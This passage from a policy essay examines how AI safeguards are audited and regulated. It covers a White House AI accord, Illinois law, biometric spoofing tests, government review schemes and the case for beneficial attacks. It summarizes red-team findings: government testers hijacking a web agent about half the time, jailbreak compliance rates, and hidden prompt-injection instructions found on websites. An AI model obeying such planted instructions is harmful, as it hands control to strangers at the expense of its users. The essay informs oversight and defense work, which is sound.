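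The accord has four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats and keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and gets any problems fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on the findings.

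The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding," and it sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in December 2026. By December 31, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form its internal monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The companies set no date for finishing an audit. The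 order is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards for the auditor to check.

Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could keep its commitment by hiring a team to attack its safeguards for six months, while another could do so by paying a consultant to review a few documents.

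Even a good auditor could be given too narrow a job. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's wording, which calls for assessments of whether controls "are operating as intended," but the company decides what it intends. If it designs a classifier to stop only crude requests, and the classifier does so, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended even though skilled attackers get past it. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could close this gap if the standards specify how strong an attacker each defense must withstand.

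The government may also take a larger role later. In October, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. According to the accord, its measures might one day become law.

### What Illinois requires

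In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes as the only AI law in the United States that requires outside audits. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Starting on January 1, 2028, each of them must hire an independent auditor every year.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks a company's "compliance with the requirements of this Section" and does not have to test any safeguards. The section requires a company to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied,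 explains any important deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The section also covers public reports on new models, so the audit is somewhat broader than checking whether the company followed its own framework.

How much an audit reveals about a defense depends on what the company has promised. If a company's framework commits it to keeping the success rate of skilled attackers below 1%, its auditor would have to examine the evidence closely and might want to repeat some of the attacks. The auditor of a company that promises only to "consider" red-teaming could issue a clean report on a classifier that nobody has seriously attacked. SaferAI's low scores for measurable targets suggest that current practice is closer to the second case.

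The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which might lead an auditor who doubted a published block rate to measure it. But the auditor is entitled only to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, and a company could argue that this means documents and does not include attacking the model.

The law is stricter about independence than the accord. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties run up to $3 million per violation, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. The station also reports that lawmakers addressed concerns from Anthropic and others when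 they clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit.

The law also leaves out most everyday attacks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. A prompt injection that makes a hospital's chatbot leak a patient's record is far below that threshold.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would instead have the government license the organizations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. Licensing would answer Desai's question about who qualifies as an auditor. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar arrangement.

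### Masks, replicas and accredited laboratories

Outside laboratories routinely test how well biometric systems, which recognize people by their faces or fingerprints, resist deliberate attack. Someone who wants to unlock another person's phone can hold up a photograph, wear a mask or press a silicone copy of a finger against the sensor. The industry calls these presentation attacks. Phones and identity-checking services defend against them by looking for signs of a live person, and vendors pay laboratories to try to get past these checks.

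The laboratories follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3. A laboratory conforms by planning, running and reporting its tests as the standard requires, according to the conformance clause on the Czech standards site nlfnorm.cz. The standard has no pass mark, so a vendor that advertises "ISO compliance" is telling buyers only that a laboratory tested the product properly. To judge how well the product resists attacks, buyers need to find out which attacks the laboratory used and how many succeeded.

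The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to sign in without a password, adds a pass mark and separates testing from certification. Under its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025), FIDO-accredited laboratories evaluate products, and FIDO certifies those that meet its requirements. The vendor pays, but a laboratory that passed bad products to please its customers would risk its accreditation. According to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Comparison* (2022), the laboratory also tests the whole system, including how well the system recognizes its rightful users, measured on a varied group of people.

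For the spoofing tests, the laboratory enrolls a small group of volunteers and makes replicas of their faces or fingers. Level A attacks, such as a printed photograph, are cheap and easy, while Level B attacks, such as a mask or a molded fingerprint, take more skill. The laboratory tries each kind of replica repeatedly and counts how often the system accepts it.

The FIDO Alliance has tightened its limits on how often a biometric system may accept a replica. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2018) set the limit at no more than 20% of attempts for most kinds of replica and no more than 50% for any kind. In the 2023 edition, the limits were 15% for the lower security level and 7% for the higher one. At 7%, a system could accept 10 out of 150 attempts with a silicone finger and still pass. If attempts are independent, a thief with five tries would get in about 30% of the time, so FIDO also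 limits how many attempts a system may allow.

A laboratory's report is easy to confuse with a FIDO certificate. When FIDO certifies a product, a body that neither made nor tested it takes responsibility for the conclusion that it meets FIDO's criteria. BioID's *Liveness Detection Certification, FIDO Certification and PAD Evaluations* (2020) describes how the vendor had the German laboratory TÜViT test its face system. TÜViT used criteria it considered stricter than FIDO's, so BioID regards the FIDO criteria as met. BioID may well be right, but it drew that conclusion itself from the laboratory's work.

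Biometric testers also face a trade-off between security and convenience. A vendor can make almost any system resist masks by setting it to reject nearly everyone, including genuine users. ID R&D, a company that sells such systems, explains that vendors could tune a product for one kind of error during a test and use a different setting in practice. The 2023 revision of the ISO standard therefore introduced a combined measure, which adds the rate of accepted impostors to the rate of rejected genuine users at the same setting. A system that accepts 5% of impostors and rejects 3% of genuine users scores 8%. AI auditors could combine the rates of missed attacks and refused harmless requests in the same way, though simply adding them would count a missed bioweapon request and a refused homework question as equally bad.

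A FIDO certificate leaves much unchecked. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds fake video directly into the software. The contents list of the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) includes these attacks only for remote face verification, so a certificate for a phone's face or fingerprint sensor does not cover them. Testing whether a system works equally well across demographic groups is optional, and vendors can declare some error rates themselves. A certified system may therefore lock out people with darker skin more often than others, and the buyer might not find out.

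A fixed list of attacks works fairly well for biometrics because the attacker has to get a physical object past a sensor. A limited number of materials look like skin, and each replica takes time to make. The damage is also limited, because a silicone finger opens one person's devices and the thief usually needs to have the device in hand. A 7% success rate may therefore be tolerable. Laboratories also know exactly what counts as a failure, which is the system accepting an impostor.

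Even so, the list needs regular revision. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024) added deepfake videos to both attack levels years after people began making them.

Language models are much harder to test from a list of known attacks. An attacker can type anything, rewrite a failed attempt in seconds and post a successful one online for others to copy. A developer that knows the list can train its model to refuse those exact attacks without making it much safer. Nasr and colleagues succeeded where earlier testers had failed by tailoring their attacks to each defense. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend borrowing from penetration testing, in which security experts search a computer system for unexpected weaknesses and combine small ones into a serious attack. A list of known jailbreaks can still serve as a minimum. An auditor can fail a model with little effort if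 last year's published attacks work on it, but a model that resists them all still needs penetration testing.

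## The case for government review

A laboratory can report that skilled attackers get past a chatbot's defenses 7% of the time, but it has no authority to decide that the public should accept this risk. If the chatbot can help somebody make a biological weapon, the people in danger include many who have never used it. The case for government review starts from the fact that these people can't protect themselves by switching to a competitor, but they can vote.

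British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee conclude in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. One such decision is whether to wrongly refuse thousands of requests to avoid missing one dangerous one. An official who makes it is accountable, at least in principle, to both the pharmacist whose question the chatbot refuses and the people the refusal protects. But a classifier's settings will decide few elections, so this accountability is weak unless officials publish their decisions and reasons.

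Governments also know things about attackers that companies don't. A developer deciding whether its biology safeguards are worth their drawbacks has to guess how many people are seriously trying to make a weapon, while intelligence agencies have informants and intercepted messages. The committee cites Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, who has described rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. But officials may be unable to share their evidence, and a developer could end up turning away biologists without an explanation.

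Finally, governments can make cooperation compulsory. Developers agreed at a summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. The following year, Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that Britain's new testing institute had been unable to get access to some of them. The largest developers can also limit private evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. A legislature could make access a condition of selling the product.

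### Expertise, politics and delay

Opponents doubt that officials would review these defenses well, partly because governments struggle to hire specialists. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government does, and that there is little expectation of truly certifying a model as "safe." It compares today's models to the airplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and research. That comparison also supports government review, since regulators began inspecting airplanes long before anyone knew how to make flying safe.

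A government can also have bad motives. It may approve weak defenses because it wants its country to win the AI race, or find fault with strong defenses because it has quarreled with the company.

Review takes time, too. A developer that needed permission for every change could not quickly block a new jailbreak or relax an overcautious filter.

The last objection is that review could harm competition. A large company can pay for lawyers and withstand a month's delay more easily than a start-up can, and it has more influence over the rules. In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024).

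Funding can at least partly resolve the objection about expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, and the Commons committee calls it an internationally recognized center of expertise. Political pressure is harder to deal with, because the people who fund government reviewers can usually dismiss them.

### The main arrangements

Governments have tried several forms of review, and in most of them the developer still does much of the work.

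| Arrangement | What the reviewer examines | Who does the examining | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | Models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | National security agencies | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | Voluntary |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Abilities and safeguards | Government testers | By agreement with the developer | Voluntary |
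| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Resistance to attack, among other things | Usually the maker, sometimes an outside body | Before sale, starting in December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Severe risks, including through adversarial testing | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision | Before and after release, since August 2025 | Binding |
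| UK AI Security Institute | Abilities and safeguards | Government testers | By agreement with the developer | Voluntary |
| California and New York laws | Risks and safeguards, which the developer must describe publicly | The developer | Since January 2026 in California, from January 2027 in New York | Binding |
| US medical device review | The maker's evidence on cybersecurity | Food and Drug Administration | Before sale | Binding, with power to refuse |

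### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs several agencies to develop classified benchmarks that test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," who are meant to help secure critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or permits for new models.

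The benchmarks measure what a model can do, which is mainly evidence of whether it needs safeguards. A model that can break into a bank's network probably needs strong ones, but that result does not show whether its existing safeguards would stop a criminal. Officials may well test the safeguards by attacking them during the 30 days, though the order does not require them to.

The length of the window was a compromise. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

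Outsiders can't tell how the reviews work. The administration finished its framework for them by the beginning of August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say which companies took part. Sam Altman did disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive."

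De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review before release is reasonable, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. She objects to the lack of rules. She argues that developers should be able to find out which models the review covers, how long it can last, who gets early access and how to appeal, and that the public should learn something about the outcome. She would also let a developer release its model when time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. She points out that export controls on encryption have used published thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. This seems a fair way to protect secrets, because an attacker would learn little from knowing that a review lasted three weeks.

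Companies may also find the voluntary scheme hard to refuse. In the summer of 2026 the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, which may make developers reluctant to turn down an invitation from the NSA. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined. It also sees a risk to trade secrets and an advantage for companies that become trusted partners. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organizations have early access and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them.

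The NSA has expertise that few civilian agencies can match, but it has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, so it benefits from models that are good at hacking and from flaws that others don't know about. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may be reluctant to hand unreleased models to an American spy agency.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money, and several already work for the agencies involved. This would help with expertise and independence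 from the companies, but it would do less about political pressure, since the centers depend on government funding.

### CAISI and the states

The United States also has a civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. The June order does not name it. CAISI works with developers by agreement and has tested defenses as well as abilities. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users. By combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, the staff could take control of it about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The example supports government testing, though the testing depended on OpenAI's invitation.

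CAISI has also published comparisons that customers could use. In its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. That gap is too large to dismiss, but the result also suited an administration that wanted customers to choose American AI. Such results would be easier to trust if CAISI were as ready to publish bad news about American models.

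Instead, CAISI stopped publishing its assessments. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that Congress had begun asking why in August. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let politicians soften the findings, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

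CAISI's budget is $10 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a high-assurance audit of one leading developer would cost several million dollars a year, so it could afford only a few even if it did nothing else. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards.

State laws rely on disclosure. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report on new models when they release them, and normally notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules and a 72-hour deadline for incidents. Neither law requires an official to examine a defense before release, but both give regulators and journalists promises they can compare with what later happens.

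### Europe's AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in writing resistance to attack into law. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system behaves. Where appropriate, the maker needs measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. These measures should suit the system's risks and context, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*. The article sets no maximum success rate for attackers, so somebody still has to decide whether a system's defenses are sufficient.

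*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes deliberate interference with a system from ordinary changes in the data it receives. Wearing specially printed glasses to fool a face-recognition system is deliberate interference, while poor light is an ordinary change. Article 15 of the Act covers the two in separate paragraphs. Its wording on attacks refers to "unauthorised third parties," which clearly covers a hacker who plants a prompt injection, but less clearly covers a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot.

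High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include many of those used in hiring, lending, education, policing and border control. For most of them, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality controls and technical documents against the act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. The act doesn't require an outsider to try attacking a hiring system before an employer uses it to reject applicants.

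The main exception is biometrics, including systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. Systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a phone's face unlock, are not included. Makers of biometric systems in this category need an assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body, unless they have fully applied official European standards or specifications that cover the requirements, in which case they can choose to assess the systems themselves. AI that is part of a product such as a medical device goes through the product's usual assessment, which often involves a notified body.

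These standards matter because a maker that follows them is legally presumed to have complied. They were late, which was one reason the EU postponed the rules in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems in listed areas such as hiring and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. These dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the act only if its design later changes significantly, so a maker that releases a weak defense in November 2027 may not have to strengthen it.

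Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Article 55 requires developers of the largest models, those that could pose what the act calls systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This amount is easy to measure, but De Mooy notes that later training can change what a model does without using much computing power.

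Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Signing it is optional, and Meta declined. Signatories agree that their safeguards should withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. They also agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model, unless it is as safe as another that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable when auditors are scarce, but it removes the outside check for the models that are hardest to evaluate.

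A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the postponement did not affect them. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July amendment extended the AI Office's authority to certain products built on general-purpose models. For these products, the office can demand information, carry out inspections and impose daily penalties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European officials therefore have considerable power to act against a bad defense, but they are likely to use it after customers have the product.

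### Britain's institute and its missing powers

AISI, which the UK government founded in 2023, studies advanced AI. Its staff measure what models can do, attack their safeguards, and advise developers on how to evaluate those safeguards. AISI is not a regulator, so developers can refuse it access, and it can't make anyone act on its findings.

In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This makes sense for many defenses. A medical regulator knows more than a general AI agency about what happens when a hospital chatbot refuses a nurse. But a universal jailbreak works on the underlying model, so every regulator whose industry uses that model would face the same problem,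 and none would be responsible for fixing it.

The Commons committee's report, which came out on November 18, 2026, lists ten gaps in British safeguards:

1. Ministers have not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. No law gives officials access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and use inside the company are insufficient.
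5. Developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
7. No authority has adequate power to restrict or halt a release.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, as when a developer lets anyone download a model.
9. People who suffer harm lack adequate routes to compensation.
10. Whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

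The first gap affects most of the others. A regulator with access to every model and the power to stop any of them would still need to know how much risk is acceptable.

Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that, under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent verification, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. A material change in a system's safeguards would trigger a new assessment. Developers might also speak more freely to AISI if it were separate from the regulator, because its testers couldn't punish them. The separation would help less if the regulator could demand everything the testers learned.

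The government has not yet turned these recommendations into law. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that on November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs he wanted an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. He hopes to secure it at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and AISI is expected to propose technical standards well before then, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). International rules matter particularly to Britain because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

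### How medical device review works

Before an internet-connected medical device such as an insulin pump goes on sale, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews its defenses against attack and can refuse permission to sell it. Since 2023, federal law has required makers seeking that permission to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. They must also provide patches, list the device's software components, and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA can reject an application that lacks this information without reviewing the rest.

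The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025) describes the evidence the agency wants from a device's maker. The maker works out how someone could attack the device, explains which control deals with each threat, and tests the controls. The tests should include penetration testing, and the maker should report the testers' methods, how long they spent, and how independent they were of the designers. If an outside firm did the testing, the FDA wants the firm's original report. The maker must also explain any decision to leave a flaw unfixed.

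FDA reviewers mostly read this evidence and do not attack the device themselves. The agency therefore needs enough experts to recognize a poor test, but not enough to run every test. A small AI regulator could work the same way, using private laboratories for the attacks and its own staff to question the results. But reviewers may miss an attack that neither the maker nor its testers thought of.

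The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also covers attacks specific to AI models, including data poisoning, model inversion and theft, and inputs altered to cause errors. An attacker might, for example, change a scan so that the software misses a tumor. The draft recommends that makers explain their controls against such threats and submit results from suitable security tests. Draft guidance is not binding, but it gives makers an idea of the questions they will face.

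In 2014 the FDA advised medical device makers that security controls should not unreasonably hinder access to a device in an emergency. A password might stop someone from tampering with a defibrillator, but it could also delay a nurse trying to save a patient. An AI regulator could likewise ask how often a system wrongly refuses requests as well as how often attacks succeed.

The FDA also has ways to reduce delays. In 2022 Congress let it approve some future changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan." In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, what results they must achieve, and what their benefits and risks are. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but other changes may need one. The FDA also generally lets makers install a patch without new clearance if it only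 strengthens security.

A similar plan could work for a chatbot's classifier. Suppose a regulator approved weekly retraining on new jailbreaks, as long as the classifier still blocked 99% of a hidden set of attacks and refused no more than 0.1% of harmless requests (both figures are invented). The developer could respond to an attack the same day. If it wanted to exceed the refusal limit, it would have to justify the change to the regulator.

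Medical review is much slower than most AI development. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary device application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. Many of these applications also rely on a comparison with a device already on the market, which would provide little assurance if the older product had weak defenses too.

A medical device also has a stated purpose, so reviewers know who will use it and what harm a failure could do. The same general-purpose model, by contrast, may help with homework and write software for a bank. The FDA's approach would therefore suit a hospital's diagnostic assistant better than the model it is built on, unless the regulator first chose a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and reviewed the model's defenses against those.

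## The case for giving a say to the people a system is used on

The maker of an insulin pump and the patient who wears it both want to keep hackers out. Face recognition at a protest is different, because the person trying to defeat the system may be a peaceful demonstrator who is afraid of the police. The case for giving affected people a say is therefore mostly about whether a defense is necessary, since a reviewer should sometimes reject a defense that works perfectly.

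Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, begin with who chooses these systems. It is usually police forces, employers and landlords who deploy face recognition, and the people it is used on often can't opt out or vote on it. Clearview AI, for example, collected photos from the web so its customers could identify strangers. Anyone who wanted to opt out had to send the company a picture of their government ID.

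People who have no better way to object to a system may try to fool it. Security engineers call them attackers whatever their motives, and a defense that stops thieves will normally stop these people too. In 2019 the US military research agency DARPA announced a project to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived," without specifying who might deceive it. Albert and colleagues conclude that securing a system can affect the rights of the people it is used on, so engineers should find out how customers will use it.

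### Attacks with good uses

Membership inference can show whether a face-recognition company trained its model on someone's photo. That person might then have grounds to sue, and a researcher could work out where the company got its images. A defense against membership inference would hide this evidence. But the same defense protects patients in a medical study, so its value depends on whose records are in the data and whether those people consented.

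Adversarial examples can protect people in photographs. A photographer at a protest could alter pictures slightly before posting them, so that viewers can see what happened but software fails to detect the faces. EqualAIs, a project at MIT, built a tool to make such alterations. If developers train face recognition to ignore them, the photographer has to blur the faces or risk exposing the demonstrators.

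The third example concerns lenders. If a bank keeps its credit model secret, attacking the model may be one of the only ways to find out whether race or sex affects who gets a loan. Albert and colleagues call this model inversion, but their description is closer to what is usually called model extraction, copying a model by studying its answers. A cap on queries would hinder an investigator as much as a competitor trying to steal the model. Google (2026) reported frequent extraction attempts by private companies.

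A regulator could require the company to give researchers and investigators supervised access, so they don't necessarily need the system's defenses to be weak. Europeans can already ask a company whether it holds their personal data. Protesters are a harder case, because no police force will give them permission to evade its cameras.

### The arms race

Albert and colleagues also worry that repeated rounds of attack and defense could leave people under more invasive surveillance than they started with. They imagine a state that uses face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest. The protesters put on masks, so the state adopts software that recognizes partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with patterns that confuse the software, and the state counters with a newly released toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu. When the protesters try 3D-printed glasses, the state gives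 up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

The paper concedes that this may seem far-fetched. The last step also poses a problem for its argument, because a state determined to identify protesters might move to gait recognition even sooner if nobody would strengthen its face recognition.

The recommendations draw on efforts to restrain the commercial spyware industry. Companies that sell machine-learning systems should follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and turn away customers with poor human rights records. They should not help a customer harden a system against people whose rights are at risk, such as protesters under an authoritarian government. They should also make abuse harder, for example by building in logs of customer use and attacks, or by making the system shut down when it is misused. The logs would need careful handling,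 since a record of every attempt to fool a face-recognition system could also serve as a list of protesters.

Albert and colleagues don't claim this would be enough. They conclude from the history of spyware that voluntary measures have trouble stopping systematic human rights abuses.

### A gap for protesters is a gap for criminals

A bank robber can wear the same adversarial glasses as a protester, and Albert and colleagues acknowledge that a face-recognition system can't tell the two apart. A weak defense also protects protesters unevenly, because someone who has read the research and owns a 3D printer may avoid recognition, while most of the crowd will not.

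If the police should not identify protesters, a law can forbid it, which protects everyone in the crowd. Several US cities had banned their police from using face recognition by 2020. At a workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy held with Stanford, MIT and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, Deb Raji, who studies AI audits, called for prohibiting some uses of AI. Legislators can then require strong defenses for the uses they allow, such as unlocking a phone.

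This is a good answer in a democracy but not in the state Albert and colleagues imagine, where the government that would have to pass the ban also runs the cameras. A foreign vendor's refusal to help may be the only check left. But a vendor that knows enough about its customer to refuse to harden a system against attack usually knows enough to refuse to sell it, which would protect the protesters better. Refusing to harden the system makes the most sense when the vendor has already sold it and can't take it back.

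### Why researchers rarely ask

In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) investigated why so few specialists in adversarial attacks develop them for people like protesters. They examined 91 papers from the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that had begun requiring authors to discuss the wider impact of their work. Of the 88 papers that included such a discussion, 62 treated resistance to attack as good regardless of the system's purpose, and only 11 clearly did not. Thirty-eight portrayed attackers as bad and defenders as good, while eight rejected that view.

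The statements are weak evidence of what researchers believe, because 58 of them mainly repeated the paper's conclusions and the people who classified them were also making the argument. Still, many red-teamers and auditors presumably learn from this literature. A reviewer who has come to believe that robustness is always good may check carefully whether a defense works without asking whether it should exist.

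The idea of beneficial attacks has since gained some followers. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) proposes a research field devoted to them, provided the attacks don't introduce new kinds of harm to society.

Website owners have gone ahead on their own. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources and found 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems, most of them hidden from human readers. About 4,100 tried to protect data, for example by telling a model not to train on a page or reuse someone's profile, and about 3,100 tried to detect bots. Nearly 8,900 tried to disrupt whatever AI was reading, often by telling it to output random numbers. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. (Some instructions had more than one purpose.)

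A defense against prompt injection blocks a website owner's "do not train on this" along with an attacker's commands. A reviewer should probably approve it anyway, because owners would lose little and users would gain an assistant that strangers can't easily hijack. In tests on 13 models, instructions like the owner's worked at most 8% of the time. Websites can use a standard file, robots.txt, to tell automated visitors what is off limits, though AI agents don't always respect it. Making agents respect it would help owners more than leaving agents open to hidden commands.

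### Defenses against unlikely attacks

A defense can also be unnecessary because nobody would bother with the attack it stops. A large body of research on attacks against image systems usually assumes that an attacker starts with a random image and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized this research in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, but found no convincing example.

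The usual justification was the altered road sign. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern of stickers, but it is much easier to knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing ones. A driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera tickets doesn't need an adversarial license plate, because some sprays are meant to make plates unreadable in photos.

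Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defense then available for images of handwritten digits. It resisted small changes well, but it failed completely when they changed only the background and left the digit readable. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

Many of these defenses make a model less accurate, which an attacker can also exploit by submitting unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. The extra errors harm the people the system judges even if nobody ever attacks it. For example, if a defense made a hiring system misread more applications, some applicants would miss out on jobs.

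Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He pointed out that even very rare errors are dangerous if an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. He preferred to compare models under realistic conditions, including how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one such comparison, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

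Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a formula for this. Suppose a model has accuracy *A*, attacks make up a share *p* of its inputs, and a defense reduces its accuracy by *z*. Assume that every attack on the undefended model succeeds, while the defended model is as accurate on attacks as on everything else. If all errors are equally costly, the two models break even when

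*z* = *A* × *p*.

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, a defense is worthwhile only if it reduces accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. This calculation excludes training, which can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model. Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build a robust model and to look first for protections outside the model.

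The result changes a great deal if attacks are more harmful than ordinary errors, as Raff and colleagues recognize. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even condition becomes

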